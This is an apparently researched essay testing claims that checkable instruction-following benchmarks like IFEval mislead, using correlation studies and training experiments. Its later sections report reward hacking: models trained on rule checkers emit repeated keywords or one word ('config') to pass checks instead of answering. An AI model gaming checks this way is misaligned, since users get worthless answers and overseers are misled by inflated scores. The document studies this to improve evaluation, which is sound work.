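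Some of these failures are not defects, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers. A developer might be happy with a model that won't state falsehoods on request, even though it would disappoint a user who wanted a quiz with some wrong options.

### What users ask for

Researchers wrote the instructions in all of these benchmarks, so none of them can settle whether checkable instructions resemble the ones people really give. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts constraints from real users' messages on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The first version of the dataset has 11,813 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each.

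The researchers took the first message of each conversation and discarded code, toxic language and anything not in English. They used a language model to classify whether each request contained constraints, and kept the 10% it classified with the highest confidence. Another model split those requests into separate constraints and sorted them into eight types. People who checked 100 of the splits rated them above 4.6 out of 5 on average for correctness, completeness and independence.

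| Type of constraint | Can a short program check it? |
|---|---|
| Include or avoid something | Sometimes, if the user names an exact word |
| Focus or emphasis | Rarely |
| Length | Usually, if the user gives a number |
| Format and structure | Usually |
| Style and tone | Rarely |
| Persona and role | Rarely |
| Editing an existing text | Sometimes |
| Quality, such as accuracy or clarity | Rarely |

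The right-hand column is a rough judgement, not part of the study. Lior and colleagues found that the two most common types of constraint both concern content, namely what to include or avoid and what to emphasise. Since these are the two most common types, length and format together can't make up more than half of all constraints.

The true share of constraints that concern length, format or exact wording is probably well below half. The researchers gave the model five worked examples of how to split a request, which contain 24 constraints in all. A short program could check only two of them, both word counts. The others include writing in slang, adding a catchy chorus and explaining a disease to readers with no medical background. The five examples were chosen for teaching and are not a random sample, so the count is only an illustration. A cautious estimate is that between a tenth and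 a half of the constraints in such requests concern length, format or exact wording, and the rest concern content, tone, role or quality.

The estimate can't be much more precise, partly because it depends on what counts as a constraint. In one of the worked examples, a user wants a blog post about toasters that answers eleven questions, such as how long a toaster lasts and where one brand makes its appliances. The example divides this request into eight constraints, all about content. Someone else might reasonably treat the questions as the task itself and count no constraints. Counting this way across the dataset would raise the share of constraints that concern length and format. The 10% filter also favours users who spell out what they want. *SEQUOR* (2026), which also extracts constraints from real conversations, notes that some messages contain no task, only a greeting or a remark about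 how the user's day went.

Surge AI's statement that real instructions and script-checkable ones have "almost no overlap" is therefore too strong, since people do ask for 150-word paragraphs and tables. The overlap is also larger if one counts requests instead of constraints. If a fifth of constraints are checkable and they fall at random among requests with 3.25 constraints each, about half of the requests would contain at least one checkable constraint. But in most of those requests, a script would check one constraint and miss two others.

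One request in the study asks for a 100-word summary of computer science for a high school student. A program can count the words but can't determine whether a teenager would understand them. A summary that follows only one of these instructions is not much use to the person who asked for it.

### Workplace requests and unstated requirements

Another difficulty, Samsung researchers found, is that users leave some of their requirements unstated. For *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people used the company's in-house assistant, and more than 40 staff then wrote prompts based on that use. The public part of the benchmark has 1,329 prompts in 12 languages, covering 44 kinds of task such as drafting emails, translating and extracting data from tables.

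Each prompt has a checklist that covers what the user asked for and what any sensible user would expect. A person who asks for a translation, for example, doesn't usually add that it should mean the same as the original. The staff thought of many of these expectations only after reading several models' answers and noticing what was wrong with them. Until somebody adds a requirement to the list, a program can't check it, and a judge model can't do so reliably.

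An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 31 models, at 69.07%. A judge model marked the answers, and its agreement with the majority of three human evaluators was only moderate, at 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. The evaluators marked the answers without the checklist, which may explain some of the disagreement.

TRUEBench supports Surge AI on unstated requirements but contradicts it on overlap. The workplace tasks include summaries with a set number of lines, bullet points and JSON output, all of which a short program could check. Bullet points and JSON are also IFEval instruction types. Office workers have practical reasons for such requests, since text often has to fit into a slide or another program. However, the prompts are imitations of real use, and they are probably more demanding than the originals because Samsung told its writers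 to be as specific as possible and to include several constraints where they could.

### Whether the rankings carry over

A developer choosing between two models may care less about their exact scores than about which model is better, and IFEval is a good guide to that. Lior and colleagues ranked 14 models by how many real users' constraints they met, according to a judge model. The correlation between this ranking and the IFEval ranking (Kendall's tau) was above 0.78, so the two tests put at least 89% of all pairs of models in the same order.

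This is the best evidence that IFEval scores carry over to real instructions, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because the 14 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A very large model will outscore a tiny one on almost any test. The ranking on real constraints also agreed about as well with the rankings on MMLU and GPQA as with the ranking on IFEval. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine, GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and neither tests whether a model follows formatting rules. So the agreement may come mostly from general ability, which improves with size and helps on all of these tests.

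TRUEBench's rankings follow the same pattern, correlating at 0.93 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, and at 0.91 with GPQA's most difficult questions. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, which came 8th on the GPQA questions and 24th on TRUEBench. When models are close in overall ability, as most leading ones are, such exceptions matter more than the general pattern. For example, the Claude and Gemini models that tied on Artificial Analysis' index ended up far apart on IFBench.

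The study of real requests also gives a reason to keep using programs for some of the scoring. All 14 models did markedly worse on length than on other constraints. Lior and colleagues suggest that either the models are bad at hitting a length or the judge model is bad at measuring it. The second explanation is plausible, since they checked 20 of the judge's answers by hand and found 5 wrong. They suggest that a word counter might measure length better. The benchmark *ComplexIF* (November 2026) uses programs to check explicit format rules and a judge model for open-ended instructions about meaning.

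## Whether test scores predict how people rate the answers

Surge AI says that easily checked scores often fail to correlate with what users care about, but it gives no figure. Other researchers have published a figure for IFEval that contradicts this claim. Across 23 models, IFEval scores and human votes produced almost the same ranking. Most of that agreement disappears among the best of those models. Simple statistics explain how both results can be true.

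### What a correlation is worth to someone choosing a model

A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if one rises steadily with the other, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks and so measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models.

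To compare a proxy with a goal, first put both on a common scale by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. A standardised score of 2 is then two standard deviations above average. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, which roughly means that they form a bell-shaped cloud around a straight line, a model with a score of *z* on the proxy has an expected score on the goal of

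> E[goal | proxy = *z*] = *r* × *z*.

If a model's proxy score is 2 standard deviations above average, its goal score should be about 1.8 standard deviations above average when the correlation *r* is 0.9, but only 0.6 when *r* is 0.3. Someone who picks models by the proxy therefore gets, on average, a fraction *r* of the improvement they would get by measuring the goal directly.

Individual models scatter around this expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.3, about a quarter of the models that score 2 on the proxy are below average on the goal. At *r* = 0.9, this almost never happens. If two models are picked at random, the one with the higher proxy score is also better on the goal with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 86% at *r* = 0.9 and 60% at *r* = 0.3.

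These figures assume that the trend continues to the top of the scale. It may not continue if developers have trained their models to raise the proxy score.

### IFEval scores and votes on Chatbot Arena

The figure for IFEval comes from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, in which Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) studied whether models that are good at judging answers are also good at writing them. They proposed a benchmark based on that idea and compared it with existing ones, including IFEval. For human opinion they used the Chatbot Arena ranking of 18 April 2025, which comes from visitors' votes between pairs of answers, in the version that adjusts for the influence of an answer's style on the votes.

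The 23 models ranged from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10th in the Arena, to Tulu 2 70B, which was 119th.

| Benchmark | How it grades answers | Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose score | Program | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o as judge, on Arena-Hard's prompts | Judge model | 0.911 |
| Arena-Hard | Judge model | 0.905 |
| IFEval, strict score | Program | 0.880 |
| MixEval | Comparison with known answers | 0.816 |
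| AlpacaEval | Judge model | 0.761 |

With only 23 models, the small differences near the top of the table mean little. But IFEval did at least as well as benchmarks that use a judge model to read every answer, and better than some of them. Liu and colleagues remark on its strong performance for a benchmark designed to test formatting instructions. When they averaged the IFEval ranking with the GPT-4o judge's ranking, the correlation rose to 0.958, which suggests the two methods measure partly different things.

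If Arena votes are a fair guide to usefulness, this is strong evidence against Surge AI's claim, at least for IFEval and for models that differ as much as these.

Differences in model size don't fully explain the correlation, at least on a rough check of the published scores. Seven of the 23 models are nearly the same size, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, and ranking those seven by IFEval gives their Arena order except for one swap between neighbours, a correlation of 0.96.

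Progress from one generation to the next probably explains much of the link between IFEval scores and Arena rankings. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 models scored 84.1, 87.9 and 92.2 on IFEval and ranked 65th, 56th and 37th in the Arena. Developers improve many things between releases, so the models may have become better at following precise rules and more pleasant to use without one causing the other. Someone who only wants to pick the better model doesn't need to know the cause.

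No comparable figure seems to exist for IFBench, the harder benchmark with 58 new instruction types.

### Four Llama 2 models and 2,104 annotators

The largest comparison of benchmark scores with ratings from paid people also found mostly strong correlations, but it covers only four models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 160 standard benchmarks and subtests. They then collected human ratings of the same models on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. A total of 2,104 people took part, and at least three of them compared each Llama answer with one from GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

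Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. One of the strongest correlations was for a test of whether a model follows instructions that go against its usual behavior, which is perhaps the study's closest equivalent to a letter-avoidance test. The benchmarks did not include IFEval.

There were five exceptions. In three categories, ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose: safety, handling attempts to draw out dishonest answers, and handling attempts to draw out harmful ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. In the other two, open question answering and "language assistance" (such as making a message to a neighbour about a parking space sound friendlier), ratings had no clear relationship with most benchmarks. Language assistance is close to the sort of writing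 that Surge AI thinks benchmarks neglect, but the study's separate category for writing and content creation was not an exception.

The thousands of raters make each model's average rating more precise, but each correlation is still calculated from only four models. Two random rankings of four models agree completely one time in 24. The study compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 human scores, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs would give identical rankings by chance. A Pearson correlation across four models has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

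The four models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Any two abilities that improve with size will correlate across them, even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, the number of words one of these models can spell might predict how well it gives career advice.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings of each model from its benchmark scores, using the other three models to fit the equation. The predictions were close, but the equation had about 150 inputs and only three data points, and a guess based on model size might have done as well. They warn against reading too much into this result because the sample is so small. Their finding that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations was unavoidable, because four scores can vary in only three independent ways once the average is subtracted.

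### Why so many benchmarks predict one another

Benchmark scores fairly often correlate highly with human votes. For 29 models, *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) reported correlations with Arena ratings of 0.78 for ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, and 0.76 for the MMLU exam. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.97 across 13 models for HotpotQA, which requires models to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

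HotpotQA was the best predictor of votes among many tasks, and only 13 models were compared, so its result was probably partly luck. It tests whether a model can link facts from two encyclopaedia entries, and few people vote for a chatbot for that reason. These results suggest that benchmarks and votes both reflect general ability, and that a test can predict votes well without measuring anything that voters noticed.

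In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) show how much the tests overlap. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method gives a new model one question at a time and uses its previous answers to choose the next. After 16 questions, it estimated the model's scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of under seven percentage points.

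A *latent factor model* is a way to look for the abilities behind such overlaps. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. The basic model is

> *B* = *LF* + *E*,

where *B* is the table of scores, *F* contains each language model's hidden abilities, *L* describes how much each puzzle set depends on each ability, and *E* is the error particular to each set. The average Spearman correlation between two puzzle sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. Size is therefore a substantial part of what the tests share, but far from all of it.

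In the basic version, one hidden ability explained 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets had in common, and it rose with model size. Kearns argues that this ability is partly just a measure of size, and proposes a version in which size influences the abilities. In that version, two large factors explain 41% and 36% of the variation. It also rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, and a version that rescales the scores but leaves out size splits the variation in almost the same way. Whether a single ability dominates therefore seems to depend more on the scale of the scores than on whether the analysis accounts for size.

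None of this shows that a benchmark measures the quality in its title. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a psychological test should correlate strongly with other measures of the same quality and less strongly with measures of different ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both standards to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each is supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

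Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as tests of each kind agreed among themselves, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Safety tests with the same label often disagreed, and some tests seemed mislabeled. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

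How a benchmark grades answers also mattered. When Desai and colleagues compared multiple choice, exact matching and judge models, a shared grading method predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Two benchmarks can therefore agree partly because they grade answers the same way. The IFEval result is more convincing than most correlations between benchmarks because counting letters with a program has almost nothing in common with asking people to vote for an answer.

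The researchers also discarded four benchmarks because their scores depended too much on whether models answered in the expected format. Some tests of other subjects therefore partly test instruction following, which may help explain why IFEval scores agree with scores on so many other tests.

### Which ratings and which tasks

A score that predicts a model's overall popularity may still be poor at predicting how people rate it on a particular task. In *Language Model Council* (2024), people rated nine models on tasks that required emotional intelligence, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the general Arena ranking, which also comes from human ratings. Using only Arena prompts about emotional matters raised the correlation to 0.52. How well test scores match ratings can also vary by language. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) compared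 translated benchmarks with Arena ratings for 17 models and found correlations from 0.60 for Czech to 0.87 for Polish.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether benchmarks of common sense predict success at tasks that need it. They gave 23 models from six families four well-known benchmarks, including one that involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They compared the scores with results on eight other tasks, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what somebody falsely believes.

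Benchmark scores predicted results fairly consistently on two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For most of the other tasks, the relationship was weak or depended on how the researchers counted correct answers, and for one it was sometimes negative. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had only about one model in common. A typical model's position differed by six places out of 23 between the two rankings.

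After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. The eight tasks were also small multiple-choice tests, some with fewer than 70 questions, so they are only slightly closer to real use than the benchmarks. The results are still evidence against the assumption that a good proxy for one ability will also work for related ones.

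Gevers and Daelemans repeated the comparison with revised versions of four benchmarks, in which other researchers had removed or reworded flawed questions, and found no consistent improvement. WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, correlated with the false-belief task at 0.88, but its reworded version correlated at only 0.35. Flawed questions are therefore not the main reason for the weak predictions, and even a benchmark with perfect prompts could predict poorly.

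### Why the agreement fades among leading models

Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but height is a much weaker predictor of who is the best player on a professional team, where almost everyone is tall. A correlation shrinks when a comparison covers only a narrow part of the scale, an effect statisticians call *restriction of range*.

The size of the effect follows from the equation for the expected score. Across all models, the goal equals *r* times the proxy plus some scatter, and the scatter has a variance of 1 − *r*². Now take a group of models whose proxy scores have only a fraction *u* of the original spread. The trend and the scatter stay the same, but the part of the goal's variance that comes from the trend shrinks from *r*² to *r*²*u*². The correlation within the group is then

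> *r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If *r* is 0.9 and the group has a fifth of the spread, *r*′ is 0.18 / √0.2224, or about 0.38. The last column below uses the earlier formula for two randomly chosen models. Its values are approximate because scores in a narrow group may not follow a bell curve.

| Spread of the group, compared with all models | Correlation within the group | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better |
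|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| A half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |
| A fifth | 0.38 | 62% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

The 23 models in the Arena comparison fit this pattern. The top 11 in the Arena have about a quarter of the full group's spread in IFEval scores, and the Spearman correlation among them, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.34. Choosing the top 11 by IFEval instead replaces one model and raises the correlation to 0.47. The formula predicts 0.46, but any figure for so small a group is uncertain, as the effect of replacing one model shows.

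Some models' Arena ranks did not match their IFEval scores. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score, 92.2, but tied for 37th in the Arena with GPT-4o mini, which scored 84.3 on IFEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.2 on IFEval and Llama 3.1 70B scored 87.9, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 38 places higher in the Arena.

Correlations with scores on practical instructions show the same decline. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Tencent, tests whether models follow instructions while translating, such as keeping a web page's code intact, using a client's glossary or writing formally. Programs check the rules that have a definite answer, and a judge model scores tone and use of context. Across 15 models, the ranking correlated at 0.92 with IFEval and 0.87 with IFBench. Among the top eight, the correlations fell to about 0.65 and 0.55. A company that needs translations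 would probably care more about these skills than about avoiding the letter "c", though the scores are not human ratings.

Benchmarks scored by judge models lose accuracy in a similar way. *CHARM* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval and the Arena. In the comparison of 23 models, the correlation was 0.76, or 0.75 with AlpacaEval's correction for length. Liu and colleagues found that every benchmark of this type did worse than its makers had reported, and they think the stronger models in their sample made ranking harder. Their use of the style-adjusted Arena ranking may also have lowered the correlations.

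### Giving some questions more weight

Most benchmarks count every question equally, although some questions may predict which answers people prefer better than others do. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to find better weights. They took results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's leaderboard, set IFEval aside, and used the questions from the other five to predict which models would give better answers to IFEval's prompts.

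No people rated those answers. The researchers used *reward models*, which are programs trained on earlier preference ratings to estimate how good an answer is. If *x*ᵢ lists which questions model *i* got right and *w* is the list of weights, the model's new score is *s*ᵢ = *w* · *x*ᵢ. For each pair in which the reward model preferred model *i* to model *j*, the method adds a penalty of

> log(1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)),

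which is large when the new scores put the two models in the wrong order. A computer then adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible.

The researchers learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. With equal weights, the correlation between benchmark scores and one reward model's helpfulness ranking was 0.15, too low to distinguish from zero. The new weights raised the correlation to 0.71. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 54%, barely better than chance, to 78%.

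Restriction of range may explain much of the 0.15 figure, which otherwise looks like strong support for Surge AI. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of originals. The group with at least 70 billion parameters therefore probably contains many closely related models with similar abilities. The improvement to 0.71 suggests that the answers to easily marked questions contain a good deal of information about preferences that a plain average hides.

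But the method depends heavily on the reward model. With a different reward model, the correlation for helpfulness rose only from 0.04 to 0.33. *CHARM* found that reward models broadly agree with Arena votes but misjudge particular language models, so the new weights could reproduce those errors. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Gutierrez and colleagues found sets of only 20 models that worked nearly as well, but could identify those sets only in hindsight. They also acknowledge that the method needs a reliable ranking to learn from, and that anyone who has one may not need a new benchmark.

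### How both sides can be right

How good a proxy IFEval is depends on which models are being compared. A small company can use it to discard the weaker half of a long list of models at almost no cost. But Surge AI's customers include the leading laboratories, which compare models near the top of the scale, often two versions of the same one. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between IFEval scores and human ratings across all models, the scores might predict which of two such models people prefer only slightly better than guessing.

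The problem is probably worse now than in the 2025 data, because even small models score around 90 on IFEval. At that level, comparing the answers directly is likely to be more informative than the score.

A narrow range of scores is less of a problem for IFBench, because strong models' scores on it still vary widely. Those differences are useful only if they reflect something users value. To check this, researchers would need to collect human ratings of the same models and compare the two rankings.

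## What happens when a model is trained to pass the checks

IFEval scores and human votes agreed across models that developers had already built. Surge AI's fourth claim is that training a model to raise such scores makes its answers worse. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, tested this on their own model in 2025. The model became much better at following rules, but a judge model rated its answers much lower.

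### How a checker trains a model

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chatbot developers often get the scores from a reward model. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2 replaced the reward model with a program for mathematics problems with known answers and for IFEval's verifiable instructions, and called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

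For instructions, one round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers take an ordinary request, such as "explain how tides work", and add one or more rules, such as "use no commas".
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. The checker scores each answer.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

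Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four contain no commas. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above average and each failing answer is 0.25 below. A clear explanation of tides without commas gets +0.75, and so does gibberish without commas. An excellent explanation with one comma gets −0.25.

It hardly matters at first that gibberish can pass the check, because a competent chatbot rarely writes gibberish. But if the chatbot occasionally produces a shortcut that passes more reliably than a real answer, training makes that shortcut more common.

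Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In *Tulu 3*, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

> *v*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL,

where *v*(*x*, *y*) is 10 if answer *y* to prompt *x* passes and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different texts have moved from the original model's. The number *β* sets the cost of moving. When Ai2 lowered *β* to 0.01 for training on rules, the model produced answers without meaningful content.

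### The Tülu 3 experiment

Ai2's released model had received only light training of this kind. Pyatkin and colleagues did much more of it, starting from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an eight-billion-parameter version already trained on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They attached up to six rules to each prompt, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and 2,000 training steps took about a day on eight graphics processors.

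They measured the effect on ordinary requests with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for answer length.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released model, with light training on rules and mathematics | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
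| Heavy training on rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Training on rules plus a preference score | 86.1 | about 30 | 31.6 |

The model did learn something general about following rules. Its score on IFBench's word rules, which include using only words whose length is a prime number, rose from 7.0 to 48.1 without any training on those rules. But in a separate test, models did worse on IFEval when the numbers in their training rules came from a different range than those in the test, such as 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20.

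The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues write that the training "slightly harms" such evaluations, which seems too mild. The model hadn't lost much knowledge or reasoning ability. Its score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark fell by about one point and its MMLU score by about two, while its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks stayed level.

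In one extreme case, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise its daily profit. The shop sold 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every one-yuan cut would sell 25 more pots. The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The prompt also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model kept repeating those five words in bold and never mentioned a price. Each repetition brought it closer to the required number of words, keywords and highlights.

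In the same experiment, the researchers also trained a raw Qwen2.5 model, which had never learned to act as a chatbot, on the rules alone. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, above most leading models of the time, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval. Training on the rules didn't cause all of that failure, since the model had no chat training to lose. Still, a buyer who looked only at IFBench would have chosen it over Claude 4 Sonnet.

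### Adding a score for the answer itself

To counter the problem, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's opinion of each answer. If *V* is the checker's reward and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

> *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7,
> *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7,
> *V* if *V* ≤ 0.

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. Suppose *V* is 1 for following a single rule. A good answer that follows the rule then earns 2, a poor answer that follows it earns 0.5, and any answer that breaks it earns 0. Gibberish that follows the rule still scores higher than an excellent answer that breaks it, but lower than any good answer that follows it.

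AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, just below the starting point. The model kept nearly half of its gain on IFEval but only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The comparison isn't exact, because this run used 1,100 steps and eight answers per prompt. Still, it suggests that the model had achieved much of its improvement on unfamiliar rules by giving worse answers.

Ai2 had earlier advised against mixing in reward-model scores, after finding in *Tulu 3* that they made results noisier. That test used mathematics problems, where a correct final answer is most of what the user wants, so a reward model's score adds less there than it does when the check is a comma count.

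### Is the loss of quality real?

AlpacaEval is itself a proxy, and its judge may penalize a heavily trained model for things that people would tolerate. Pyatkin and colleagues did not ask people to rate the answers.

The second piece of evidence is weaker. GPT-4.1 scored answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, with the rules removed from the prompts it was shown, and rated the original model higher than the trained one. This test favours models that ignore the rules. If the user banned the letter "c", a model that complied may have had to choose strange words, and the judge would not know why, while a model that ignored the ban could write normally. AlpacaEval does not have this flaw, since it consists of ordinary requests with few such rules. The trained model's lower score there suggests that its answers also got worse on prompts where following a strange rule could not explain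 the decline.

Some loss of quality is also acceptable when it comes from following the instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Nobody could write a very good recipe under that rule, so a model that tries should not be marked down for the lower quality.

In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues addressed much of this objection in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They repeated the training on Tülu 3 and on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning before the answer. One of the researchers had also worked on Ai2's experiment. Averaged over the five settings, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27% to 45%, while a judge model's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

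This judge didn't see the rules either, but the researchers also separately examined prompts that a model had passed both before and after training. Ratings for those answers fell by 1.26 points. The original model had followed the same rules and written better answers, so the rules can't fully account for the drop. In one case, the user asked for an explanation of a piece of Python code, with no word used more than five times in the explanation. The original model wrote a decent three-sentence explanation, while the trained model wrote only "config", which also passes the check.

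Yoon and colleagues then used three benchmarks in which the judge is given the whole prompt, including AdvancedIF, which Surge AI helped build. Training on the checks improved the result in only 14 of 45 comparisons (nine measures in each of five settings). For Tülu 3, the score for following format rules rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while the score for useful and factual answers fell from 58.9 to 50.0. The judges were still language models, but they could no longer reward a model simply for ignoring a rule they hadn't been given.

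This is good evidence for Surge AI's fourth claim, at least for small models and heavy training on checks alone. It also comes from researchers who don't sell human-written rubrics.

### Why a good correlation can break

A strong correlation between a proxy and the goal before training doesn't guarantee that training on the proxy will improve the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

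The regressional effect comes from imperfect measurement. If a score is usefulness plus random noise, the highest scores are partly due to luck, so the expected improvement in usefulness is scaled down by the correlation *r*, as in the previous section. But as long as *r* is positive, a higher score still means higher expected usefulness, so noise alone can't explain why AlpacaEval scores fell.

In the causal version, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise a class's grades without teaching the students anything. General progress from one model generation to the next probably raised both IFEval scores and Arena votes. Training on letter bans raises the IFEval score directly, without the other improvements that used to come with it, so on its own it would leave the model about as useful as before.

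The extremal effect can make things worse when people push a measure beyond the range in which they observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which rises with height differently near the ground than above a certain altitude. The 23 models in the Arena comparison were ordinary chatbots that generally tried to answer the question. A model that replies to a pricing problem with five bold keywords is far outside that group, so the correlation found in that group is no reason to expect its answers to be useful.

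Adversarial effects involve people with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The nearest equivalent here is a company that trains on a benchmark's rules to impress customers who use the benchmark to choose a model. Surge AI accuses the leading laboratories of something like this. Such a motive isn't needed to explain the behaviour of Ai2's model, because Ai2's researchers rewarded exactly that behaviour.

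El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If such gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), pushing the measure to its extreme can lower performance on the goal. Their result doesn't transfer directly to a pass-or-fail check, but it fits the flower-shop answer, which can get full marks for following the rules and still be worthless.

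### The curve of rise and fall

Three years before Ai2's experiment, OpenAI researchers measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They wanted to know how far a developer can train a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, trained a language model against each smaller model, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

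The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

> *R*(*d*) = *d* (*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *R* is the gain over the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers fitted to each reward model. (This *β* has nothing to do with the penalty above.) The first term makes the curve rise and the second pulls it down. Setting the slope, *α* − *β* − *β* log *d*, to zero gives the peak:

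> *d** = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), with a gain of *R*(*d**) = *β d**.

The gain returns to zero at *d* = e^(*α*/*β*), which is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at *d* = 2.7 and is back to zero at 7.4. The developer can't see this decline in the proxy score, which is still going up.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so developers could train against them longer. The language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the formula also fits methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

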